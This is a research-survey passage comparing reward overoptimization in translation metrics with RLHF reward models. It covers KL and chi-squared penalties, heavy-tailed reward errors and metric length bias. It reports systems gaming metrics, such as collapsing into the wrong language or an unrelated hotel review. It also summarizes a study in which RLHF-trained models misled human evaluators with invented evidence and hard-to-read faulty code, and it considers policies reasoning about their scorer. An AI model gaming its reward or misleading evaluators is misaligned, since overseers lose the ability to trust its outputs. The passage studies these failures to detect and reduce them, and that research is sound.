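Wu and colleagues also had people compare translations at only a few settings. When a larger version of CometKiwi selected from 30 attempts, annotators preferred the selected revisions to the first translation for accuracy, fluency and style. They rated the revisions above the best of 30 independent samples for fluency and style, but below it for accuracy. The researchers suspect that the source text loses influence as the conversation grows longer. In line with this, showing the model only its first and most recent translations raised the COMET score from 83.3 to 83.7.

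That loss of accuracy is not evidence of a peak, because the two sets of translations came from different sampling methods with the same n. To look for a peak, researchers would need ratings of the same system's translations at several values of n, with enough translations at each value to detect a small decline. Stiennon and colleagues did this for summaries, and raters' preference for the summaries rose and then fell.

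## What do KL penalties do, and what takes their place in translation?

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a policy from the base policy. This reduces the damage from a flawed reward, but it holds back real improvements as much as false ones. Translation researchers often train with little or no KL penalty. They have other ways to keep a system close to sensible translations, such as continuing to train it on reference translations or choosing outputs that resemble its other samples.

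### The best policy under a penalty

With a penalty of weight λ, the developer looks for the policy π that maximizes, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The solution is the formula that DPO starts from:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

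$$\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

With λ = 1, if one output scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7. This is true whether the extra point reflects better quality or an error in the reward model. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving λ, so a penalty weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

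Suppose a translation system produces a mediocre translation of a sentence 70% of the time, a good one 29.9% of the time, and a fluent one in the wrong language 0.1% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and their gold scores are 0, 1 and −5. The table shows the best policy for three penalty weights.

| Penalty weight λ | Mediocre | Good | Wrong language | Average proxy | Average gold | KL (nats) |
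|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 58.1% | 40.9% | 1.0% | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 48.9% | 8.9% | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 8.9% | 88.3% | 4.51 | −4.33 | 5.79 |

A weight of about 2 gives the highest gold score. Reducing the weight to 1 eliminates the whole gain, even though the good translation is now the most common output. At 0.5, the system nearly always answers in the wrong language. The proxy score keeps rising as the weight falls, so a developer without gold scores couldn't tell which weight to use.

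The formula also gives the penalty needed to prevent an observed collapse. When Liu and colleagues trained against MetricX, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. Suppose every wrong-language translation earned the same extra reward over the rest. To keep their share below 10%, λ would have to be about 3.5 times that extra reward. But a real improvement worth the same extra reward would then become only 1.33 times as likely relative to the alternatives, so the system would learn very little.

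### Penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalty weights with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy, not on the penalty weight. A larger penalty made the KL divergence level off sooner, which had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

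The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence. This follows from the formula, because π\* has the highest proxy reward of all policies at the same divergence. Any policy that beat it would also have a higher penalized objective. The formula doesn't guarantee a higher gold score, and in this experiment the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold, so the gap between the two scores widened.

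The researchers warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings), and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's built-in limit on each policy update appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* mentions that the optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This may explain why the larger policy in its experiments didn't overoptimize sooner than the smaller one. If a larger policy is just a better prior, it starts from better outputs but doesn't optimize harder against the reward model.

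### When the reward has extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as quality plus an error, as in the analysis of Goodhart's law above. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and still have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

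Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy but occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. Suppose its outputs have a reward above t with probability 10/t. This adds at least about 10 points to the average reward, whatever t is. The table compares the KL divergence when the base policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t² (heavy-tailed) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (not heavy-tailed).

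| Reward threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain the extra 10 points falls toward zero as the outputs become rarer and more extreme. If those outputs get their rewards from errors, average quality hardly changes, because 99.99% of the outputs are the same. No penalty weight λ is large enough to prevent this, because the sum Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite for every λ.

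The penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The factor e^(r/λ) then splits into one factor for quality and one for error, so the error doesn't affect which quality levels become more common. At a given λ, the policy reaches the same quality as it would with a perfect reward, but with a higher KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality then grows without limit as λ shrinks, provided that quality has no upper bound among the possible outputs.

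To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Starling, with 7 billion parameters, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama-2-7B-chat, so its tail looked light. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, more than best-of-60,000 sampling, and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme ones may exist.

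If the tails are light, heavy-tailed errors can't explain the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. The same dependence causes the failure in the three-output example, where the worst output has by far the largest error.

Errors that depend on quality can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. In one of the paper's examples, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one point of average quality and is zero for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary outputs with large positive errors. As the required score rises, the average quality of the outputs that reach it approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but that overlooks how the better outputs in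 the ordinary range need a smaller error to score highly.

A bounded reward prevents the failure caused by heavy-tailed error, and translation metrics are often bounded. In *MT-R1-Zero*, for example, CometKiwi adds between 0 and 1 point to the reward. Translation systems have collapsed anyway, which fits the view that dependence between error and quality is the more common problem.

### Other measures of distance

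A developer can also penalize a different divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Chi-squared therefore puts a much heavier penalty on outputs that were very rare under the base policy. In the three-output example, reducing λ from 2 to 0.5 raises KL from 0.04 to 5.8 nats and chi-squared from 0.14 to 779.

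Their argument starts from the correlation ρ between proxy and gold scores on the base policy's outputs. If ρ is positive, then

$$\frac{\text{gold gain}}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each σ is the standard deviation of that score under the base policy. If the right-hand side is positive, quality must have improved. In the example, ρ is 0.79, so the proxy looks good before optimization. At λ = 2, the formula guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.055, and the actual gain is 0.065. At λ = 1, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing, and the gold score has indeed fallen.

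Laidlaw and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing the square root of chi-squared, with a weight of σ_proxy√(1 − ρ²), or 0.30 here. The best policy under this penalty produces the good translation 97.4% of the time and the wrong language 2.6% of the time. Its gold score is 0.84, whereas no KL penalty gives a score above 0.36. The example favors chi-squared because its one exploit starts out very rare. But it shows that policies at similar KL divergences can differ greatly in quality, which can't be seen by varying only the weight of a KL penalty.

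The gain was much smaller in practice. The researchers trained a chatbot against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold standard. The base policy had a gold score of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. Training with the best KL penalty instead raised it to 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. These are medians over five runs, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the difference between the two penalties may be luck. The much larger gap between using either penalty and using none is compatible with the finding that a penalty works like early stopping, because the comparison doesn't include an unpenalized run stopped at its best point.

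What the penalty compares may matter more for systems that take many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which barely changes any single decision but eventually takes blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the individual decisions with KL gave a gold score of −73.4 (in thousands), no better than the base policy's −72.6. Penalizing changes in the situations the policy reached and its actions there raised the score to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two approaches are equivalent.

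### Training on good translations at the same time

Translation researchers have reference translations, which most chatbot developers lack. They can therefore keep ordinary training going alongside the reward. Yan and colleagues did this with the English–German system that had collapsed into hotel reviews, using the loss

$$w\,L_{\text{MRT}}+(1-w)\,L_{\text{likelihood}}$$

L_MRT is the minimum-risk loss with BLEURT as the metric, and L_likelihood is the negative log-probability of the reference translation. As the share of the likelihood loss grew, the damage to the other metrics gradually disappeared. The best results came at w = 0.4 and 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady and the metrics trained on human ratings rose.

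They also compared adding the likelihood loss with stopping early. Before its collapse, the system trained on BLEURT alone had gained more on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE than the system with the likelihood loss, but its BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. Early stopping therefore didn't have the same effect as the likelihood loss. Without human ratings, it's unclear which system translated better.

The likelihood loss measures distance in the opposite direction from a KL penalty. It is large when the system gives the reference a low probability, but it doesn't directly depend on how the system distributes the rest. Suppose a system began producing the hotel review for half of its outputs and otherwise behaved as before. Its likelihood loss would rise by only log 2, or 0.69 nats per sentence. If the base policy produced the review once in a million outputs, the KL divergence would be 6.2 nats. In principle,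 the likelihood loss is a weak defense against exploits that are rare under the base policy, although it was enough in this experiment.

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) builds the same idea into a relative of DPO called CPO. According to *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024), CPO replaces DPO's base policy with a uniform one, which gives every output the same probability and so cancels out of the loss. CPO then adds a likelihood term for the preferred translation:

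$$L_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi(y_-\mid x)}\right)-\log\pi(y_+\mid x)$$

The likelihood term comes from a constraint on the KL divergence from the distribution of preferred translations to the policy. If that distribution puts all its probability on one translation per source, the divergence is exactly −log π(y₊|x). Later work such as *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) uses the same loss.

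CPO's extra likelihood term addresses a weakness that Rafailov and colleagues found in DPO, which can let a policy put 99% of its probability on a response that nobody rated. In their three-response example, the term is 5.3 for such a policy and 0.69 for one that splits its probability between the two rated responses.

However, this ties the policy to the preferred translations rather than to the base policy. If those translations were selected by metric score, the policy is also tied to the metric's errors. In the tablets example, CPO would train the system to copy the wrong dose, while a KL penalty would at least pull it back toward the base policy's mixture of right and wrong doses.

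### Adding word overlap to the reward

Researchers can also use the reference translation in the reward itself. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that BLEU fell rapidly when training used only COMET or CometKiwi as the reward. The paper attributes the drop to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source, and adds BLEU to the reward to prevent it.

*MT-R1-Zero* uses such a mixture without a KL penalty. The table gives its English–Chinese results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

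| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| CometKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| BLEU and CometKiwi | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

The mixture kept about 70% of the CometKiwi gain and raised BLEU by nearly 10 points. But the system trained on CometKiwi alone scored highest on XCOMET, which wasn't part of any reward. XCOMET may share CometKiwi's errors, so this doesn't settle whether adding BLEU improved the translations.

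### Dropping unlikely words

Excluding words below a probability threshold during sampling prevents unlikely outputs, whereas a KL penalty only discourages them. If the sampler in the three-output example never produced the output in the wrong language, the gold score at λ = 0.5 would be 0.76 instead of −4.33. Removing that output moves the base policy by only 0.001 nats.

The threshold applies to each word separately, so it doesn't exclude every unlikely sentence. Once a translation has switched to Chinese, for instance, the next Chinese word may be quite likely, so the threshold has to block the first one. It also can't remove an error that the base policy makes often. Liu and colleagues' model, for example, often wrote in the wrong language even before training.

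### Agreement with other samples

MBR decoding has a built-in restraint, because a strange output that has little in common with the system's other samples scores badly unless the metric has a serious flaw. This restraint can be too strong. If the metric gave 1 to identical outputs and 0 to all others, MBR would usually select the mediocre translation in the three-output example because it is the most common.

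Unlike KL, agreement depends little on small differences in wording if the metric is good. A system can therefore change its phrasing without reducing its agreement with its other samples, which is what MBR measures.

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies this idea to RLHF, using the MBR objective as a regularizer for best-of-n. A simple rule of this kind multiplies each candidate's average agreement by a weight w, adds the result to its reward model score, and selects the candidate with the highest total.

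Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers to a question. Nine have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and a reward of 1. The tenth exploits the reward model and gets a reward of 5, but its similarity to the others is 0.1. The average agreement with the other answers is 0.81 for each of the nine and 0.10 for the tenth, so the rule rejects the tenth only if w is above about 5.6. At that weight, the rule would also reject an excellent answer that was equally unusual. This problem may be worse for chatbots than for translation systems, because good chatbot answers vary more than good translations.

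### Translation studies that varied the KL weight

At least two translation studies have compared KL weights, and neither found much effect on quality. *MT-R1-Zero* compared a weight of 0.01 with no penalty, training a 7-billion-parameter model three times in each setting. CometKiwi scores improved about equally in both. The responses, which include the model's reasoning, eventually became longer without the penalty. The researchers dropped the penalty because it seemed to restrict how much the model explored different response lengths. But CometKiwi was also the reward, so its rise doesn't show whether either system had begun to exploit it.

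The other study, *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026), trained the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 with GRPO. The reward was the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, a model that measures how similar in meaning two sentences in different languages are. The study evaluated the translations with chrF++, which was not part of the reward.

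| KL weight | English–Basque chrF++ | English–Traditional Chinese chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.14 | 19.20 |
| 0.001 | 51.03 | 18.59 |
| 0.01 | 51.23 | 18.97 |
| 0.05 | 51.14 | 18.77 |

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that the penalty was unnecessary because they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the original network unchanged. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the whole network.

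The weights may have been too small to matter. GRPO rescales rewards so that the candidates for each sentence have a standard deviation of about 1. If rewards on this scale were normally distributed and the scale stayed fixed, the optimum under a penalty weight of λ would have a KL divergence of 1/(2λ²). The largest weight in the table gives 200 nats, far more than most training runs are likely to reach. Keeping the optimum within 10 nats would take a weight of about 0.22.

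The scores in the table also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which is a form of early stopping, so they can't show whether a penalty would have prevented a later decline. By the end of one of the study's longer runs, 10,000 steps of training on news text, the chrF++ score for Tibetan had fallen below 2, even though the researchers had trained only an adapter.

The researchers blame GRPO's rescaling of rewards. Late in training, the candidates for a sentence earned almost the same reward, and the rescaling turned tiny differences between them into large updates. A fixed KL weight would have become weaker relative to the reward at that point. The researchers recommend early stopping for long runs. They varied the KL weight only for Basque and Traditional Chinese.

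## Where does the comparison between translation metrics and reward models fail?

Translation metrics and reward models differ in at least seven ways that could make overoptimization milder, worse or harder to notice. Researchers have confirmed that most of these differences exist. Measuring the effect of any one of them would require optimizing the same system with and without that difference, and no study in either field seems to have done exactly that.

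### The source text limits what a good translation can be

A good translation has to convey what the source says, but two good answers to an open request may have almost nothing in common. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan et al., 2023) measured this difference using datasets in which several people had done the same task. In one, ten translators each translated 500 English sentences into German. In another, annotators wrote five replies to each of about 1,000 short conversations. It compared pairs of texts by their words, parts of speech and meaning. The translations varied little and the replies varied most, with many pairs of replies completely different in wording.

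The contrast is partly due to how the replies were collected. The annotators had instructions to avoid short, generic replies, and one person often wrote several replies for the same conversation, so that person could deliberately make them different.

Translation has a narrow range of good outputs, which should make overoptimization milder because a metric can check each translation against the source. The narrow range also allows simple rules, such as the one He et al. used to reject translations of unusual length. That rule works because the source gives a rough idea of how long its translation should be, whereas a request for advice doesn't indicate how long the answer should be.

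But the source limits only which outputs are good. A translation system can still produce any text a chatbot can, including a hotel review, and the metric has to give low scores to texts unrelated to the source. Some metrics are poorly suited to this. BLEURT's input, for example, doesn't include the source. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which QE models relied heavily on a translation's fluency rather than its match to the source.

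The difference also depends more on the task than on the field. A chatbot's answer to an arithmetic question is more constrained than the translation of a poem. Researchers could test the effect of constraint by training one model against one reward model on both tightly constrained and more open-ended tasks, then comparing where human ratings peak.

### Some metrics have a reference to compare against

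A reference translation should also make a metric harder to exploit, since an output far from a correct translation should score lower. Zouhar and colleagues provide a small test. They scored a real system's translations and a file of empty lines with two metrics from 2022: COMET, which uses a reference, and CometKiwi, which doesn't. A human rater would give an empty translation 0.

| Direction | COMET, real | COMET, empty | CometKiwi, real | CometKiwi, empty |
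|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.837 | 0.335 | 0.800 | 0.315 |
| English to Chinese | 0.862 | 0.392 | 0.791 | 0.319 |
| German to English | 0.855 | 0.353 | 0.794 | 0.537 |
| Chinese to English | 0.803 | 0.374 | 0.787 | 0.467 |

For German to English, the gap between the scores of real and empty translations was 0.50 for COMET, which uses the reference, and 0.26 for CometKiwi, which doesn't. For translation out of English, the two metrics' gaps were almost the same. The metrics are separate models, so the reference may not explain the whole contrast. CometKiwi scored the empty line above the system's translation for 8 of 550 German–English sentences, and COMET did so for one.

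References didn't prevent the worst collapse in translation. BLEURT compares each translation with a reference, but it scored the hotel review highly whatever the reference was. The ranking version of METEOR also used a reference, but that didn't stop systems from padding their translations.

The systems Yan and colleagues trained against reference-based COMET and UniTE did not collapse, while several systems trained against QE metrics did. This may suggest that references help prevent collapse, but the experiments also differed in systems, languages and training methods. A fairer test would train the same system with and without references, using a metric that supports both, such as MetricX-24.

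RLHF sometimes has a reference too. Gehrmann notes that when a task has a verified answer, as in mathematics, the model that supplies the reward mostly checks whether the response matches that answer.

### Raters judged different systems' outputs

A translation metric learns from ratings of many systems entered in WMT over many years, which should help it score unfamiliar translations. RLHF developers often ask raters to judge responses from the model they are about to optimize. This narrower data should make the reward model more accurate at the start of optimization.

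Neither the training data for translation metrics nor the training data for reward models reliably covers the outputs that optimization produces. A reward model's advantage over a metric fades as the policy changes, as happened with the reward models for Reddit summaries and video subtitles.

The breadth of WMT's data also helps less than it seems to, because nearly all of it is genuine machine translations. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that metrics trained mostly on machine output often underrate human translations, which are more varied. Metrics that misjudge good translations because they are unfamiliar will probably misjudge strange bad ones too.

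A metric trained on ratings from many years can learn to score translations partly by when they were produced. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET with the year of the competition written in front of each translation. Average ratings had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. On one fixed set of translations, changing the label from 2019 to 2021 raised the retrained metric's average score from 0.737 to 0.749. Real translations carry no such label, but they may contain subtler signs of when, or by what kind of system, they were produced. A system optimized against the metric could learn to imitate those signs without translating any better.

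Another advantage of RLHF is that developers can collect new judgments on the optimized policy and retrain the reward model, which Gao and colleagues recommend doing periodically. Translation metrics get a slower version of this through WMT, where some competitors now use metrics to select their translations and raters judge the results. Later metrics can learn from those ratings. But nobody enters a system whose output has collapsed into hotel reviews, so raters never score the worst exploits.

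This probably makes translation the harder case, but the evidence is indirect, and Zouhar and colleagues call it an open question how much a QE metric gains from being adapted to one translation system. The contrast is also partial, since many reward models learn from public preference data about other developers' chatbots.

### Ratings have a ceiling

A translation can't score above 100 in direct assessment or have fewer than zero errors in MQM, but the Bradley–Terry loss sets no highest or lowest reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that raw MQM scores have no limit at the bad end, because errors add up as a text gets longer. The limit at the good end matters more, because an optimizer pushes scores in that direction.

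A ceiling limits how much one large error can earn. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and B. Under a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\frac{e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}\le e^{B/\lambda}$$

because Z is at least 1 when no reward is negative. If B is 1 and λ is 0.1, no output can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as before, so an exploit that starts at one in a million stays below 2.3%. If λ is 0.05, the limit is about 485 million times, which is no protection at all.

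In the earlier three-output example, the proxy gave 0 to a mediocre translation, 1 to a good one and 5 to a fluent one in the wrong language. The table shows how capping the proxy's score at 2 would change the average gold score.

| Penalty weight λ | Gold score, no ceiling | Gold score, ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | −4.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | −5.00 | 0.07 |

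The ceiling postpones the failure but doesn't prevent it, because the proxy still ranks the wrong language first.

For the same reason, a ceiling has little effect on best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores, or on GRPO, which rescales the rewards for each sentence.

An upper limit on the ratings doesn't always limit the metric's scores. The QE metric that He and colleagues used scored a translation with invented rules almost twice as high as the correct one, so its scores could still rise well above a correct translation's and reward an error. Conversely, developers can limit a Bradley–Terry model's scores, as Tan and Monz did, but Tan and Monz didn't test whether the limit let their metric withstand more optimization.

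### Error guidelines and mixed preferences

MQM raters work from a list of error types, which gives them little reason to reward a translation for sounding confident. A preference between two chatbot answers can reflect truth, tone, length and the rater's values, but the reward model is trained only on which answer the rater preferred. It therefore has more opportunities than a translation metric to learn to reward the wrong thing. Gehrmann lists research in which reward models or language-model judges favored confident answers, long answers, or style over content.

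Researchers have measured length bias in both fields, and in RLHF it can be strong. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Zhang and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues, who found that a simple reward for length reproduced much of the improvement from RLHF.

Zhang and colleagues ran two tests for length bias in translation. In the first, they joined consecutive segments from professional translations of English documents into ten languages, lengthening each passage from one segment to five. All six metrics gave the longer passages lower scores. On a 100-point scale where a minor error lowers the score by 4 points, MetricX-24's score fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points, depending on the language, and CometKiwi's by 1.5 to 5.6.

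The researchers treat the whole drop as bias because they assume that the translations contain no errors. This assumption is doubtful. In the 2021 study of MBR decoding, professional raters gave human English–German translations an average of 0.39 error points per sentence. Four more segments at that rate would add about 1.6 error points, or 6 points on the 100-point scale, which is about as much as the MetricX score fell. The translations MetricX scored had been carefully revised and probably contained fewer errors, but some of the drop may be a correct prediction that longer texts contain more errors.

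This kind of bias matters when a developer compares translations of different texts, for instance to filter training data. It matters less in optimization, where the metric compares translations of the same source, so the second test is more relevant there. The researchers had a language model rephrase translations, then asked two bilingual professionals to compare a shorter and a longer version of each. The researchers kept 1,759 pairs that both professionals judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric would score the shorter version higher in half of these pairs.

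| Metric or judge | Preferred the shorter, from English | Preferred the shorter, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| XCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With about 850 to 900 pairs in each direction, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The bias is clear in three cases: MetricX favored shorter translations from English, CometKiwi favored shorter translations into English, and Gemini favored longer ones in both directions. CometKiwi's bias was strongest for Japanese to English, where it scored the shorter version higher in 75.7% of pairs.

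The trained metrics therefore have a fairly small length bias, in the opposite direction to the one in RLHF. This fits the idea that error guidelines help, but the two fields' tests are too different to compare the sizes of the biases directly. Translation developers are also starting to use general language models as judges. If those judges resemble Gemini, translation could end up with the same bias toward longer outputs as RLHF.

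A metric can also have only a small bias on good translations and still give high scores to bad ones produced by optimization. Trained metrics score the shorter of two equally good translations slightly higher, yet He and colleagues' metric rewarded a translation for adding invented rules. The length test could not have revealed this, because the researchers had removed every pair in which one translation was worse.

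MetricX seems to penalize long passages because its training data contains few long texts without errors. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the metric to predict errors relative to length, the penalty shrank for passages of more than three segments. Making MetricX larger didn't reduce its preference for shorter paraphrases. In translations from English, the three sizes preferred the shorter version 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% of the time. Larger reward models were more robust to optimization in RLHF, but that improvement evidently needn't extend to a bias in the data itself.

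### Can people see the mistake?

A bilingual professional who can see the source text will usually notice a serious mistranslation, such as the wrong number of tablets, though professionals disagree much more about minor errors. A system can still exploit a metric, but a developer can find out by hiring these professionals. Their ability to spot serious mistranslations also keeps the worst errors from earning good ratings in the metric's training data.

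People often can't check a chatbot's answer as easily as a translation. If a wrong answer sounds right, human ratings may keep rising with the reward instead of peaking. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks where they knew the correct answers.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases.

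The researchers trained the models with PPO. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests that people wrote in a pilot study. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
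|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so the higher approval was mostly unearned. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the outputs after training, which is worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

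The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* argues that flaws in the setup caused much of this. The training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, so about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the text that remained. The reward model's input didn't include the story, so training could reward persuasive arguments but couldn't reliably reward correct ones. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

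The critics repeated the training with the general reward model. They restored the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and changed the prompts. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the shortened stories with the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

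Wen and colleagues replied to critics that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything in a limited time. That is true of some human feedback, but it makes the experiment good evidence that people can be misled when the reward model can't check the truth, and weak evidence that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect. To check their training code, the researchers also used correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the model misled evaluators far less often.

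Translation keeps its advantage only when developers hire people who can read both languages, and many don't.

### Policies that reason about their scorer

A system can exploit a metric without understanding how it works, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, whatever the reason for their scores. The small model that learned to write every translation twice only had to repeat itself by chance and receive a higher reward. Understanding isn't needed to explain the programs in Wen and colleagues' study either, since training rewarded passing easy tests and the students also wrote easy tests.

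A more capable policy might work out how its reward model behaves and then look for weaknesses, including ones it would almost never find by chance. Gao and colleagues, whose policies were too weak to do this, suggest that such a policy could depart abruptly from their curves. A developer who had estimated a safe KL divergence from weaker policies could not predict this change from the earlier results.

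None of the translation studies described above reports a system that reasoned about its metric, but this may be due to the models used rather than to translation itself. Many of the systems were small or could only translate, while developers now train general language models that write out their reasoning before they translate. A capable model of this kind may have been trained on papers about COMET's weaknesses. Researchers could search its written reasoning for references to the metric, although a model might exploit the metric without mentioning it.

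### Easier, harder or untested?

The table sorts the seven differences by their likely effect on translation. The expert raters are probably the most important advantage, because they let a developer discover a failure that does not show up in any automatic score.

| Difference | Translation is probably | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Source text limits good outputs | Easier | Some metrics make little use of the source |
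| References | Easier | BLEURT had references and was still exploited |
| Error guidelines | Easier | Length bias on good translations doesn't predict exploits |
| Experts can see errors | Easier | Many developers don't hire them |
| Ratings of other systems' outputs | Harder | No direct comparison with data from the system itself |
| Ceiling on ratings | Untested | Its effect depends on the optimizer and the penalty |
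| Reasoning about the scorer | Untested | Most translation systems may have been too weak |

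## Which of translation's practices could alignment researchers use?

Regular human ratings of the newest systems are the translation practice most worth copying, because the other practices depend on them. Translation researchers also evaluate with metrics they didn't optimize, hold open contests for metrics, retrain and combine metrics, and sometimes disclose which metrics they used. These practices are better at detecting overoptimization than at preventing it.

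### What makes a second measure independent?

A researcher who optimizes one measure should evaluate with another whose errors are independent of the first's. Errors are independent if, among outputs of equal quality, a high score on one measure doesn't make a high score on the other more likely. Pombal and colleagues note that researchers who switch metrics for evaluation often assume this independence without saying so.

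Metrics with different names can use the same underlying model. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between metrics in which one entry, RankedCOMET, was the 2022 version of COMET with its scores converted to ranks. Anyone who optimized for COMET and evaluated with RankedCOMET would be checking COMET against itself. Another entry, SEGALE-QE, split long texts into sentences and ran MetricX on them.

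Two metrics may also be linked in less obvious ways, by learning from the same ratings or starting from the same pretrained model. Five of the contest's nine baseline metrics started from XLM-RoBERTa. COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75 in Pombal and colleagues' data, but correlation alone doesn't show that they share errors, because two accurate metrics with unrelated errors would also correlate.

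A better test is to have people rate a sample of outputs and see whether both metrics overrate the same ones. Noise in the human ratings makes the metrics' errors look more alike than they are, so researchers should average several ratings per output. The test costs little, but it covers only the kinds of output in the sample, and further optimization may produce other kinds.

### Rating current systems every year

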